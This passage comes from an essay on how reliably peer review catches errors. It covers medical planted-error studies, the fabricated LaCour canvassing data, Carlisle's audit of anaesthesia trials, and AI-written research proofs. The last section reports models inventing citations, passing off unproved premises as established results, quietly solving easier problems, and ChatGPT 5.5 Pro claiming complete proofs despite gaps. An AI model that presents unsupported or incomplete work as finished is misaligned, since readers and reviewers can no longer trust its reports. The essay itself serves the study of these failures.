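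Schroter and colleagues warn editors that reviewers are particularly likely to miss errors about a study's context, which presumably means its background and justification rather than its procedures. A reader can often recognise biased randomisation from a single paragraph, but must know other research to judge whether a study was needed.

Noticing an unsupported conclusion also requires a comparison, in this case between a paper's conclusions and its results. In a survey that Del Mar and Hoffmann cite, reviewers of medical trials ranked this check among their most important tasks. Even so, only 32% of Baxt's reviewers noticed that the results did not support the conclusions. That is about the same as their average for all ten major errors, so the study does not show that unsupported conclusions are harder to notice than other errors.

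Errors that nobody planted provide stronger evidence that comparisons are difficult. In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) asked 260 readers to look for contradictory pairs of statements or results in a published article. Together the readers found 39 discrepancies, but on average each reader missed 95% of them. The readers ranged from medical students to professors, so not all were experienced reviewers, but they had been told exactly what to look for.

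Reviewers stopping early may also distort the comparison between kinds of error. A reviewer who finds biased randomisation in the methods section can reject the paper without reading the discussion closely, so errors in the discussion will seem harder to notice than they are.

How much an editor gains by adding reviewers depends on whether some errors are harder to notice than others. For example, suppose one reviewer finds an average of 2.58 errors in each of two papers that contain nine. In the first paper, every error is equally easy to notice. In the second, 70% of reviewers notice each of three obvious errors and only 8% notice each of the other six. Three reviewers working independently would together find an average of 5.7 errors in the first paper but only 4.2 in the second. In the second paper, at least one of them would nearly always notice each obvious error, but all three would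 usually miss each of the others. The BMJ results are probably somewhere between these two examples.

### Are planted errors realistic?

Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that the planted papers were much worse than what reviewers normally see. Some reviewers searched the literature and discovered that the papers came from published articles. A few of these reviewers assumed the papers must therefore be good, while others realised someone had corrupted them and looked harder. Reviewers may also have tried less hard because it was only a test, or harder because they knew the editors were watching.

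In the experiment by Godlee's team, one group of reviewers did not know about the study. The team combined this group's results with those of a group that received the same instructions but did know. The combined average was 1.9, within the range of the other groups, so knowing about the study probably did not make a large difference.

*Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study of real submissions, in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. This is a smaller share than reviewers found in the studies with planted errors, but a reporting deficiency is often just a missing detail, which a reviewer may have noticed and thought too minor to mention.

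These comparisons suggest that planting errors does not fully explain the high miss rates, though none gives a precise rate for ordinary reviewing. Planted errors may also be more familiar than authors' own mistakes, because an editor who knows the standard faults of clinical trials will tend to insert those.

### Training, checklists and statisticians

Schroter's team randomly divided the BMJ reviewers into three groups. One group attended a full day of face-to-face training, another received a package to study at home, and the control group received no training. More than 80% of those who took either course expected their reviews to improve. Everyone reviewed the first paper before the training, then received the second two to three months after it and the third about six months later.

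| Group | Major errors found, second paper | Major errors found, third paper |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 |
| Face-to-face training | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| Home study | 3.14 | 3.37 |

On the second paper, training helped reviewers find about one more major error, but trained reviewers still missed around two-thirds of the major errors. On the third, the differences were smaller and no longer statistically significant after the team adjusted for earlier performance.

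Training had a more lasting effect on reviewers' recommendations. In the home-study group, 92% recommended rejecting the second paper and 91% the third, compared with 76% and 74% of the control group. The papers were bad enough to deserve rejection, but the experiment included no good papers, so it cannot show whether training also made reviewers more likely to reject good ones.

Training did not make reviewers spend significantly longer on a paper. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a 2016 analysis of 22 trials, reports that reviewers spent an average of 117 minutes with training and about 109 without. Mathematics referees typically spend eight to ten hours.

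Later evidence that training helps is also weak. The 2016 analysis found no clear effect on the quality of reviews, although results varied between trials. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies and concluded that training "may slightly improve" reviewers' ability to detect errors. It also concluded that emails reminding reviewers to use a reporting checklist probably have little or no effect on how completely authors report their work.

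Adding a statistician gave better results. Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007), in *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, ran a trial with real submissions to *Medicina Clínica*, a journal in Barcelona. Every paper went to two clinical reviewers. The team randomly assigned whether a statistician would also review it and whether the clinical reviewers would receive a letter suggesting checklists. The main analysis covered 115 papers across the four resulting groups.

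Two evaluators scored each paper before and after review without knowing which group it belonged to. They rated 36 aspects of quality from 1 to 5, so totals could range from 36 to 180. The average at submission was 84.5. Papers without a statistical reviewer improved by about 4.6 points, and those with one by about ten. After statistical adjustment, the team estimated that a statistical reviewer added 5.5 points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 6.7). The largest gains were in the description of quantitative methods and the clarity of the reported results.

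The checklists added 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant. The letter only suggested using them, and nobody asked the reviewers whether they had, so the result is weak evidence of how much a checklist helps reviewers who work through it.

The papers with a statistician also had three reviewers instead of two, and Cobo and colleagues did not test a third clinical reviewer for comparison, so part of the improvement may have come from having another reader. The gains in quantitative methods suggest that expertise mattered, since that is where a statistician should help most. But the scores measure how well the final papers reported the research, not how many errors the reviewers caught, so a paper's score can rise even if its conclusion is false.

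Journals could also choose better reviewers. At *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, Michael Callaham found that reviewers whom editors rated highly reported twice as many flaws in a fictitious manuscript as those rated poorly. The correlation between ratings and the number of flaws reported was 0.53, so ratings accounted for only about 28% of the variation in flaws reported.

Editors cannot easily identify these people from their CVs. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared the backgrounds of 306 reviewers with editors' ratings of 2,856 reviews. Most of the factors tested, including academic rank and formal training in statistics or critical appraisal, did not predict better reviews. However, Schroter and colleagues cite earlier research that linked extended training in statistics and epidemiology to better reviewing,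 so it is still unclear whether such training helps.

### Mathematicians judging short proofs

None of these reviewers had a proof to check. Researchers have watched mathematicians judge proofs, but they used only short proofs and did not set out to measure how often the mathematicians missed errors.

For *How Mathematicians Determine If an Argument Is a Valid Proof* (2008), Keith Weber observed eight mathematicians judging whether purported proofs were valid, then interviewed them about what they had done. Sometimes they constructed a rigorous proof of a doubtful step. At other times they relied on an informal argument or tried the claim on examples. Examples quickly expose many false claims, but Kempe's method would probably have passed such a test.

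*Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock, 2012) compared the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year students. The students spent a larger share of their time looking at formulas. The mathematicians moved their eyes back and forth between consecutive lines more often, apparently looking for the unstated reason each line followed from the last. This should help a reader find a gap between neighbouring lines, but it would be less useful for OCB2's proof, where a later step used a result in a way that did not match its conditions.

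Eye movements show where people look but not what they are thinking, so researchers can interpret the same data differently. Mathematicians often say that they skim a proof before reading it closely. Inglis and Alcock doubted this, because on average the first reading took up about half the total time. Weber and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos reanalysed the data and concluded that the mathematicians had often skimmed first.

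Some of the mathematicians in the eye-tracking study disagreed about whether a proof was valid. The two pairs of researchers then ran a larger test together, reported in *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs* (2013). They asked 109 research mathematicians to judge one purported proof from undergraduate calculus that the integral of 1/*x* is ln *x* plus a constant.

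The argument starts from the rule for integrating other powers of *x*. If *k* is not −1, one integral of *x*ᵏ is

(*x*ᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(*k* + 1).

As *k* approaches −1, *x*ᵏ approaches 1/*x* and this formula approaches ln *x*. For example, at *x* = 2 and *k* = −0.99 the formula gives 0.696, and ln 2 is 0.693. The conclusion of the argument is that ln *x* is an integral of 1/*x*.

The conclusion is true, but the argument assumes without saying so that the limit of the integrals is the integral of the limit. This can fail, as it does for a rectangle of height *n* between 0 and 1/*n*. Its area is always 1, but as *n* grows, the height at any fixed point to the right of 0 eventually drops to 0 and stays there. The assumption is correct in the calculus argument because *x*ᵏ converges uniformly to 1/*x* between 1 and any positive *x*. An author could therefore fill the gap by showing uniform convergence,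 the same condition that repairs Cauchy's theorem.

The mathematicians disagreed substantially about whether the argument was valid. Applied mathematicians were more likely to accept it than pure mathematicians, and those who rejected it were more confident in their judgement. The researchers then showed those who had accepted it a reason other mathematicians had given for rejecting it, but most of those who had accepted it did not change their minds.

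Most of them seem to have thought that the missing step needed no justification. If they had overlooked the gap, more of them would probably have changed their answer when someone pointed it out. A referee can therefore accept an argument with a gap either because they didn't notice the gap or because they judged it harmless, and only the first is a miss. The experiment used a single elementary argument, so it cannot show how often either happens with research papers, where a referee also has to decide which pages to check.

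## Fabricated data that passed review: the LaCour study

The mathematicians in these experiments could see every line of the argument they were judging, but reviewers of an empirical paper cannot see the work behind it, which makes dishonesty easier to hide. In December 2014 the journal *Science* published a paper by Michael LaCour, a doctoral student at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Donald Green, a prominent political scientist at Columbia University. The paper had passed review and it made headlines, but *Science* retracted it less than six months later.

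### What the paper claimed

LaCour and Green reported that a single doorstep conversation, lasting 22 minutes on average, could change a voter's view of same-sex marriage for at least nine months. The Los Angeles LGBT Center supplied the canvassers. Voters had supposedly joined an online survey beforehand without knowing it was connected to the visit. They were randomly assigned a gay or straight canvasser and a conversation about either same-sex marriage or recycling. The recycling conversations served as a placebo, to separate the effect of the topic from the effect of having a visitor.

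The table gives the reported effect of talking about marriage instead of recycling, on a five-point scale of support.

| Canvasser | After a few days | After nine months |
|---|---|---|
| Gay | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Straight | 0.56 | 0.07 |

An effect of 0.77 is about as large as the difference in average opinion between Georgia and Massachusetts. LaCour and Green also reported that the people living with these voters changed their views and that a second study confirmed the results.

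This was surprising, because earlier research had found that political opinions rarely shift so far or for so long. But surprise did not make experts suspect fraud. The statistician Andrew Gelman expressed surprise at the result in a blog post, but later wrote that it had never occurred to him that someone had made up the data, which he called "a true failure of imagination" (Gelman, 2015). Jon Krosnick, a psychologist at Stanford, told a radio producer that the result sounded implausible, then saw Green's name on the paper and stopped doubting it.

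### What the reviewers and the co-author saw

The design described in the paper was good. A reviewer looking for biased randomisation, the error BMJ reviewers noticed most often, would have found none. The canvassing also took place. Green told HuffPost (2015) that the study was an elegant experiment whose outcomes nobody had measured.

Monica Bradford, the executive editor of *Science*, told HuffPost that the journal's reviewers generally look at the data presented in the manuscript. Some redo the analysis, and a few ask for the raw data. She thought that even a reviewer who asked for the data would probably not have contacted the survey company.

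The reviewers do seem to have noticed the survey's suspiciously high participation rate, with more than 12% of invited voters supposedly joining. In *Doubts About Study of Gay Canvassers Rattles the Field*, Carey and Belluck (2015) report that the journal's editor-in-chief said the reviewers believed this figure because LaCour claimed to have paid participants. LaCour later acknowledged that he had not paid them, so the reason the reviewers had for believing the false figure was also untrue.

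Green did not see much more than they did. He had no ethics approval from Columbia for the study, so he analysed only the processed files that LaCour had posted online. Retraction Watch's *10 years after the downfall of a same-sex marriage canvassing study* (2025) recounts that he called his failure to verify the original survey data "a serious mistake". He told Carey and Belluck that a senior scholar who tries to examine a junior colleague's data can seem to be pushing that colleague aside. He did ask questions, but LaCour always seemed to have an answer, along with graphs and anecdotes.

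### The survey firm and the posted data

David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, graduate students at Berkeley, admired the paper and began a similar canvassing study in May 2015. Far fewer voters agreed to take part than LaCour had reported, so they contacted the firm they believed had run his survey. Broockman, Kalla and Aronow (2015), in *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)*, report that the firm did not know of the project and had never employed anyone by the name they gave. The firm also said it could not have done much of the recruitment that LaCour's paper described.

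Broockman and Kalla then went back to the dataset LaCour had posted, which supposedly contained repeated answers from 11,948 voters. They published their report with Peter Aronow, a political scientist at Yale, four days after the firm's reply.

They first repeated one of the paper's main calculations and got exactly the published estimate, 6.8 points, which confirmed that they had the right file. A reviewer who redid the calculation would have found nothing wrong with it.

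### A baseline that matched another survey

Most of their tests used the "feeling thermometer", on which voters rated gay men and lesbians from 0 to 100. The first wave of answers looked real. Many people had chosen 50, for example, as respondents usually do. So Broockman suspected that the answers came from someone else's genuine survey. The most likely source was the 2012 Cooperative Campaign Analysis Project (CCAP), a national survey that the paper cited. Kalla found a copy in the files of an unrelated article.

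They compared the two sets of answers with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For each score, the share of people who gave that score or a lower one is calculated in each survey, and the test measures the largest difference between the two shares at any single score.

| Survey compared with LaCour's first wave | Largest difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| CCAP, whole country | 0.9 |
| CCAP, California only | 6.0 |
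| Miami, 2015 | 16.6 to 24.5 |
| Philadelphia, 2015 | 21.1 to 27.6 |
| American National Election Study, 2000 to 2004 | 24.7 to 27.8 |

LaCour's voters supposedly lived in Los Angeles County, and many had joined through friends or family. Yet their answers matched the whole country better than California. This comparison is stronger than those in the last three rows, which involve other cities or much earlier years. A lack of data probably doesn't explain why the test found no difference from the national sample, because it easily detected the six-point difference from the smaller Californian sample.

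The paper's two studies supposedly recruited voters in different parts of the county, but their first-wave answers were also statistically indistinguishable from each other.

### Follow-up waves that looked like added noise

People answer feeling thermometers inconsistently, so someone who gives a rating of 70 one month may give 55 the next. In LaCour's first study, the correlation between the first two survey waves was 0.998, where 1 would mean that one wave predicts the other perfectly. One possible reason, given in an early draft, was that the second survey started each voter's thermometer at their previous answer. Broockman and colleagues therefore focused on voters in the second study whom no canvasser was assigned to visit. The correlations between these voters' first and later answers were still between 0.96 and 0.97.

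| Wave | Answers | Exactly 50 | Exactly 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,203 | 231 | 1 |
| 2 | 1,039 | 34 | 38 |
| 3 | 1,055 | 23 | 38 |
| 4 | 1,066 | 20 | 45 |

In the first wave 19% of voters answered exactly 50, but in later waves only 2% or 3% did, while the number of zeros jumped. Both changes would occur if someone added a random number to each first-wave answer and replaced any negative result with 0. A 50 might become 47 or 58, and a 4 might become −3 and then 0. None of the 3,160 later answers departed much from this pattern, although real surveys nearly always include a few people who give very different answers the second time.

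A new answer format could also have made people stop choosing 50, but it would not explain why the later waves resembled one another less than they resembled the first. Because the later waves would have shared the new format, they should have resembled one another at least as closely as they resembled the first.

The correlations fit the noise explanation closely. If each later wave is the first wave plus its own independent noise, the correlation between two later waves equals the product of their correlations with the first. For waves 2 and 3, this gives 0.972 × 0.959 = 0.932, and the actual correlation is 0.931. Among people who first answered 50, those who moved above 50 in one wave were no more likely than the others to be above it in the next.

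Finally, Broockman and colleagues tried to reproduce the data. They took the CCAP answers, added normally distributed noise (the bell-shaped kind) with a standard deviation of 8.4 points, rounded the results and cut them off at 0 and 100. The test could not distinguish the outcome from LaCour's third wave. Noise of this size also explains the high correlations. The first-wave answers have a standard deviation of about 28.5, so the expected correlation is

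28.5 / √(28.5² + 8.4²) = 0.96.

Another, weaker sign of fabrication is that the voters canvassers reached had the same initial attitudes as those they failed to reach. People who answer the door usually differ from people who don't.

Broockman and colleagues wrote that no single irregularity was definitive. But LaCour's account would require several unlikely coincidences, while a few lines of code could explain nearly all the irregularities. Some parts of the data remained untested, because their copy of CCAP lacked the question about same-sex marriage and LaCour's file did not identify the canvassers.

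Having the file had not been enough to expose the problem. Green had used it to calculate effects and had no reason to compare it with another survey. Broockman had noticed the strangely regular noise months earlier, but his test for a normal distribution came out negative because he had not allowed for the cut-off at 0 and 100.

### The retraction and a real experiment

In his retraction letter, quoted in WGBH's *An author of paper about changing minds on gay marriage seeks retraction* (2015), Green wrote that nobody could trace the data to source files at Qualtrics, the online survey company. LaCour said he had deleted the file by accident, but a Qualtrics representative found no evidence of that. LaCour also declined to provide contact details for the people surveyed.

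LaCour later posted a 23-page response. According to Retraction Watch, he wrote that privacy requirements had made it necessary to destroy the data, which is hard to reconcile with an accidental deletion. He also accused his critics of using the wrong sampling procedure and the wrong variable. They told iMediaEthics that none of his claims meaningfully addressed their concerns (*Mike LaCour responds to Fabrication Claims against Same-Sex Marriage Study*). *Science* retracted the paper on 28 May 2015 without LaCour's agreement, citing false statements about payments and funding.

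Canvassing could still have worked. Broockman and Kalla (2016) tested it in Miami with conversations about transgender people, again using recycling as the placebo. They invited 68,378 voters to take a survey, and 1,825 (2.7%) completed the first wave. Canvassers reached 501. Conversations of about ten minutes raised voters' ratings of transgender people by about ten points on the feeling thermometer, and voters were still more accepting three months later.

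The new results supported only part of the 2014 finding, although Retraction Watch wrote at the time that they suggested it was correct. Canvassing can change attitudes for months, but LaCour and Green had reported that only gay canvassers had a lasting effect. In Miami, canvassers who were not transgender were effective too. As with Kempe's proof, the 2014 study's argument was unsound even where its conclusion was correct.

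### Why closer reading would not have helped

Kempe's second swap and Cauchy's remainder were in their published proofs, where any reader could have examined them. But a referee could have spent 50 hours on LaCour's manuscript without finding the main problem, because the design was sound and the results followed from the data. The evidence against the study was in the individual answers and the survey firm's records. An honest mistake can occur anywhere in a paper, but an author who intends to deceive has a reason to put the false part where reviewers do not look.

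Broockman gave the credit to the posted dataset. "The hero here is open data," he told Retraction Watch.

### Trials submitted to *Anaesthesia*

The LaCour case cannot show how often access to data exposes a problem that the manuscript conceals. The best-known figures come from John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) examined all 526 randomised trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. For 153 of them, Carlisle also had a spreadsheet of each patient's measurements. He called a trial a "zombie" if he thought its false data were serious enough that a journal would have to retract it.

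| | Trials | False data | "Zombie" |
|---|---|---|---|
| With patient data | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Without patient data | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |

Carlisle counted data as false if he found copied figures, repeated blocks of numbers, impossible values or incorrect calculations, so the total includes honest mistakes as well as fraud. In the spreadsheets, he highlighted duplicates, looked for repeating sequences and counted how often each final digit occurred. Manuscripts alone rarely contain such clues, but one trial reported 32 percentages that were all calculated from even numbers of patients. If odd and even numbers were equally likely and the counts were independent, the chance of this would be about one in four billion.

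The difference between 44% and 2% overstates how much the spreadsheets helped, because Carlisle did not choose at random which trials to examine more closely. At first he requested patient data only when something had made him suspicious, such as copied text or earlier false data from the same authors. From 2019 the journal requested data for every trial from seven countries that submitted many papers, including China, Egypt and India.

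An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the comparison. Suppose 100 of 1,000 trials contain false data, and an editor requests spreadsheets for the 100 most suspicious, 40 of which are false. The other 900 then include 60 false trials. Even if the editor could detect every false trial without a spreadsheet, the editor would find false data in 40% of the trials with spreadsheets and about 7% of those without.

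Comparing the periods before and after the policy change avoids part of this problem, because the comparison includes every trial submitted. Carlisle found false data in 12 of 314 trials (4%) before March 2019 and in 61 of 212 (29%) afterwards. Among trials from mainland China, the number rose from 4 of 47 to 23 of 49. This is better evidence that the spreadsheets helped him find false data, although the quality of submissions or Carlisle's vigilance may also have changed.

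One trial allows an even more direct comparison, because the same expert examined both the manuscript and the data. Carlisle edited the manuscript through five revisions without detecting the copied data, and *Anaesthesia* published it in March 2019. The journal requested the spreadsheet that month. When Carlisle sorted its 536 rows by age, height and weight, he found several copied segments.

Even with a spreadsheet, he could miss a problem. In another trial, he did not notice repeated sequences of numbers until the fourth revision. The authors then explained that a medical student had made the data up.

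Ioannidis (2020) called the 153 trials "a biased, select sample" in *Hundreds of thousands of zombie randomised trials circulate among us*, an editorial published with the study. He added that nobody had independently repeated Carlisle's judgements, and that Carlisle would have caught mainly clumsy fabrication. He nevertheless applied the rates for the seven countries to all the trials registered there, and estimated that almost 90,000 were false. This estimate assumes that each country's few submissions to one anaesthesia journal, only four in Iran's case, represent all of its medical research.

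Later work at the same journal supports Carlisle's main point. In *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, Bramley (2024) found that problematic trials tended to have fewer authors and all came from single centres, but nothing else reliably distinguished them. Identifying them often required individual patient data, which readers often cannot get after publication.

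## Errors in research proofs written by AI

LaCour's reviewers could not see where his data came from. Readers of an AI-written proof are in a better position, because the whole argument should be on the page, as Kempe's was. People asked the models in this section for correct proofs and did not instruct them to fool anyone, yet many of the wrong proofs still looked complete.

Much of the detailed evidence comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI on problems from their own research. In February 2026 they published ten questions whose answers they knew but had not made public. Anyone could work on them with any AI system for a week, after which the group released its own proofs, each at most five pages long. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes this first round as an informal experiment. The group did not grade the answers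 or verify how much people had helped the AI, and participants discussed online which answers were correct.

The first round therefore has no official score. But the group had also tried the questions on ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, and the mathematicians who posed them wrote accounts of what went wrong. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026) sorted those failures into types in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*. The accounts describe models of early 2026, and newer models are much stronger.

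### A false premise called a fundamental result

The Φ⁴₃ measure is a probability distribution over random fields in three dimensions that comes from quantum field theory. Martin Hairer, who won the Fields Medal in 2014, asked whether adding the same smooth function to every field gives a distribution equivalent to the original. Two distributions are equivalent if they agree on which events have probability zero. At the other extreme, they are mutually singular if some event is certain under one and has probability zero under the other.

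In a simpler setting, shifting a distribution can also produce one that is either mutually singular with the original or equivalent to it. Take an infinite list of independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If we add 0.1 to every number, the long-run average moves from 0 to 0.1, so the old and new distributions are mutually singular. If we instead add 1 to the first number, ½ to the second, ⅓ to the third and so on, the two distributions are equivalent, because the squares of these shifts have a finite sum.

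Write μ for the Φ⁴₃ measure and μ₀ for the Gaussian free field, a simpler distribution based on normal ones. In outline, the model argued as follows:

1. μ is equivalent to μ₀.
2. μ₀ is equivalent to its shifted version.
3. Therefore μ is equivalent to its shifted version.

Step 1 is false. The corresponding statement holds in two dimensions but fails in three, and the correct answer to Hairer's question is that μ and its shifted version are mutually singular. The model gave no proof or source for step 1, writing that "this is a fundamental result in constructive field theory". Step 2 is true, and step 3 follows from the first two, since shifting both distributions in step 1 would leave them equivalent.

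The conclusion depends on Step 1, which is an unsupported premise. A reader who checks only whether each step follows from the earlier ones will find nothing wrong. Roby's misquoted formula had the same effect, but his readers could have looked up the theorem he was quoting.

### Local steps that nobody showed to fit together

Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford posed a problem about a surface made of flat faces in four-dimensional space. The surface is Lagrangian, which means that each face satisfies a condition from symplectic geometry, the geometry behind classical mechanics. The task was to smooth the edges and corners while preserving that condition. The model correctly showed how to smooth the surface near each corner, using a transformation that moves the corner's surroundings into a standard position. The transformations for two corners have to be compatible where the corners' surroundings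 overlap, but the model never checked this.

A circle shows why this matters, because angle can be defined continuously on each arc but not on the whole circle. Suppose three overlapping arcs cover the circle, with angles running from 0° to 130° on the first, 120° to 250° on the second, and 240° to 370° on the third, which ends 10° past the start. The angles match where the first two arcs overlap and where the second and third overlap. But where the third overlaps the first, the same points have angles of 360° to 370° on the third arc and 0° to 10° on the first. Renumbering an arc only moves the mismatch to another overlap.

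In other problems the local pieces do fit together, so the conclusion can still be true even if the proof never checks this. Abouzaid considered this kind of gap especially insidious because the proof looks complete. Kempe's readers faced a similar difficulty because his proof used two swaps that were each valid alone but not always together.

### Four types of failure, and an audit of eight proofs

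Banerjee and Bhattacharjee distinguish four types of failure. Their name for an unsupported premise is "premise smuggling".

| Type | What the model does | Example from First Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | Invents a paper or a result | Nonexistent lemmas attributed to Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel |
| Unsupported premise | Asserts a non-trivial claim without proof or citation | Hairer's question |
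| Silent reformulation | Solves an easier problem than the one asked | Lauren Williams's question |
| Compatibility gap | Gets the local steps right but never shows that they fit together | Abouzaid's question |

Williams wanted a random process that settles into a given distribution, but she ruled out processes that use the distribution to set their transition probabilities. The model responded with the Metropolis–Hastings method, which uses the distribution in this way. For example, to make a process spend two-thirds of its time in state A and one-third in state B, the method moves it from A to B half the time, because B is half as likely, and always moves it from B to A. Williams had excluded this method because it works for any distribution.

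Banerjee and Bhattacharjee had Gemini 2.5 Flash write eight proofs, covering three of the ten questions, to see how the first two types arise in practice. None of the proofs was correct. Software matched 16 of their 22 citations to real papers and was inconclusive on the other six, and the pair did not confirm that any were fabricated. But when they read the proofs themselves, they found that each depended on an unsupported premise.

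They also tried to find these premises automatically. A program searched for phrases such as "standard argument", "well-known" and "clearly", and a second model checked whether each flagged sentence made an important claim without support. The model confirmed five sentences in four of the eight proofs, and all five were real problems.

The other four proofs contained no phrases like "fundamental result" that might have warned a reader. The paper's abstract implies that all eight proofs used such phrases, but its proof-by-proof account shows that these four did not. One of the four applied a real theorem to an integral with an extra factor that the theorem does not allow for. This is a misapplied lemma, like the one in OCB2's security proof.

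The audit is too small to give reliable rates. Even if the sample were random, catching four out of eight would be consistent with a true detection rate between about 16% and 84%. It was not random, because the pair chose questions on which First Proof had already reported fabricated citations or unsupported premises. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also weaker than the models First Proof tested. The audit does show that a proof can have no errors in its bibliography and still rest on a claim that nobody has proved.

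### What referees found in newer systems

First Proof's second round, in June 2026, was a formal test. Thirty expert referees judged answers to ten new problems without knowing which system had written them. At least two referees judged each answer. OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Three academic teams entered programs that call publicly available models, and two of the programs relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro. The counts below come from the editors' verdicts.

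| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| UCLA | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

The first two columns count as passes, so the best system solved six problems. Technical faults disrupted Momus and kept ProofCouncil from answering one problem. Many of the answers that needed minor revisions were mathematically correct but failed to credit earlier work. One of the flawless proofs took a different approach from the human proof and impressed the referees.

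The failures resembled those of the first round. On a geometry problem posed by Larry Guth, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced the answer immediately from a theorem it attributed to one of Guth's earlier papers. The paper contains no such theorem, and the one the model cited was essentially the statement it was supposed to prove. In an answer to another problem, it covered easy material at length, then wrote that the crucial step followed from standard arguments, which were not sufficient. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the systems tended to write out routine steps in meticulous detail and gloss over the hardest ones.

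One problem was tempting because the likely answer is easy to guess. Take a weighted average of independent yes-or-no variables, each equal to 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0. For which *p* is the average at least *p* with probability at least *p*, whatever the weights? With three equal weights and *p* = 0.4, the average reaches 0.4 only if at least two variables equal 1, which has probability

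3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352.

This is less than 0.4, so *p* = 0.4 fails, and the same example rules out every *p* between ⅓ and ½. The people who posed the problem suspect that every *p* up to ⅓ works, but they had proved it only up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They thought the full range might be as hard to prove as a conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years.

The UCLA system and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro both tried to prove the full range. Each relied on two lemmas that do not appear to be in the sources it cited. Referees found a counterexample to one of the UCLA system's lemmas and noted that a slightly weaker form of one of ChatGPT's would settle a different open conjecture. The suspected answer may well be true, so, as with the Unbalanced Group Theorem, testing it on examples would not have revealed the flaws in either proof.

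Another error occurred in a problem about whether a random process has at most one invariant distribution, meaning one that doesn't change as the process runs. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a result that holds for almost every starting point and used it as if it held for every one. For example, suppose a process has two states, A and B, and never leaves the state it starts in. Being in A with certainty is an invariant distribution. Under that distribution, "almost every" starting point means only A, because B has probability zero. But being in B with certainty is a second invariant distribution, which the result doesn't cover. The referees thought a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate.

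Two of the rejected answers, both from Momus, tried to prove false statements. Momus also included two false inequalities in its answer to Guth's problem. Multiplying all lengths by *c* multiplies one side of each inequality by *c*⁴ and the other by *c*⁵, so each inequality must fail at some scale. A referee can do that test in a minute without knowing the rest of the proof.

Some systems reported that their answers were incomplete. On Guth's problem, where ChatGPT 5.5 Pro invented a theorem, ProofCouncil made partial progress and stated that it had not proved the result. On the invariant distribution problem, the UCLA system reported the gap in its answer, while ChatGPT claimed a complete proof. All three systems used the same underlying model. OpenAI's prompt for ChatGPT included an instruction not to return until it had a complete proof, which may have encouraged it to claim one. These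 two comparisons are not enough to separate the effect of the prompt from the effects of everything else the academic teams had added.

These referees were specialists who had been asked to judge correctness above all, and they knew that AI had written the answers. Their reports show what kinds of error the systems made, but not how many of those errors ordinary reviewers would have missed.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

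On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with results on 372 problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* that some results were verified more thoroughly than others, and that OpenAI warned that some of those without formal proofs might contain errors.

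Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes the first withdrawals. A sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. For example, the equation (*x* − 1)² − 1 = 0 has the solutions 0 and 2. If the second minus sign should have been a plus, the correct equation has no real solution, and any proof that begins by taking one fails.

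Retraction Watch reports that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, with changes that included repairing proofs, correcting statements and fixing an obsolete citation. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, was not surprised that one error had spread to three papers and expected people to find more. Together, the withdrawals and revisions affected 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%. This figure is not an error rate, because some revisions only clarified the text and one day is very little time to check so many papers.

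A formal proof rules out a sign error of this kind, as long as the formal statement matches the one in the text. AI has now written complete formal proofs of major theorems that people had already proved, including the classification of finite simple groups and Fermat's Last Theorem. It has also settled open questions. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who wrote that no previous AI-generated proof had "come close" to the standard of a top journal.

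Newer models also make fewer mistakes on familiar material. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked models to prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, using only what came earlier in the book. Claude Opus 4.6 made between seven and ten errors in each of three attempts. An AI check found no errors in the proofs by Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, but human experts confirmed the error counts only for Opus.

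Opus's errors were partly random, since it got no proposition wrong in all three runs. But it got four propositions wrong twice. If errors were independent and equally likely on every proposition, we would expect about one such repeat in every two experiments like this. The errors tended to fall on propositions with long proofs, so rerunning the same model protects less against errors on hard material than its average error rate suggests.

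### How the errors compare with human ones

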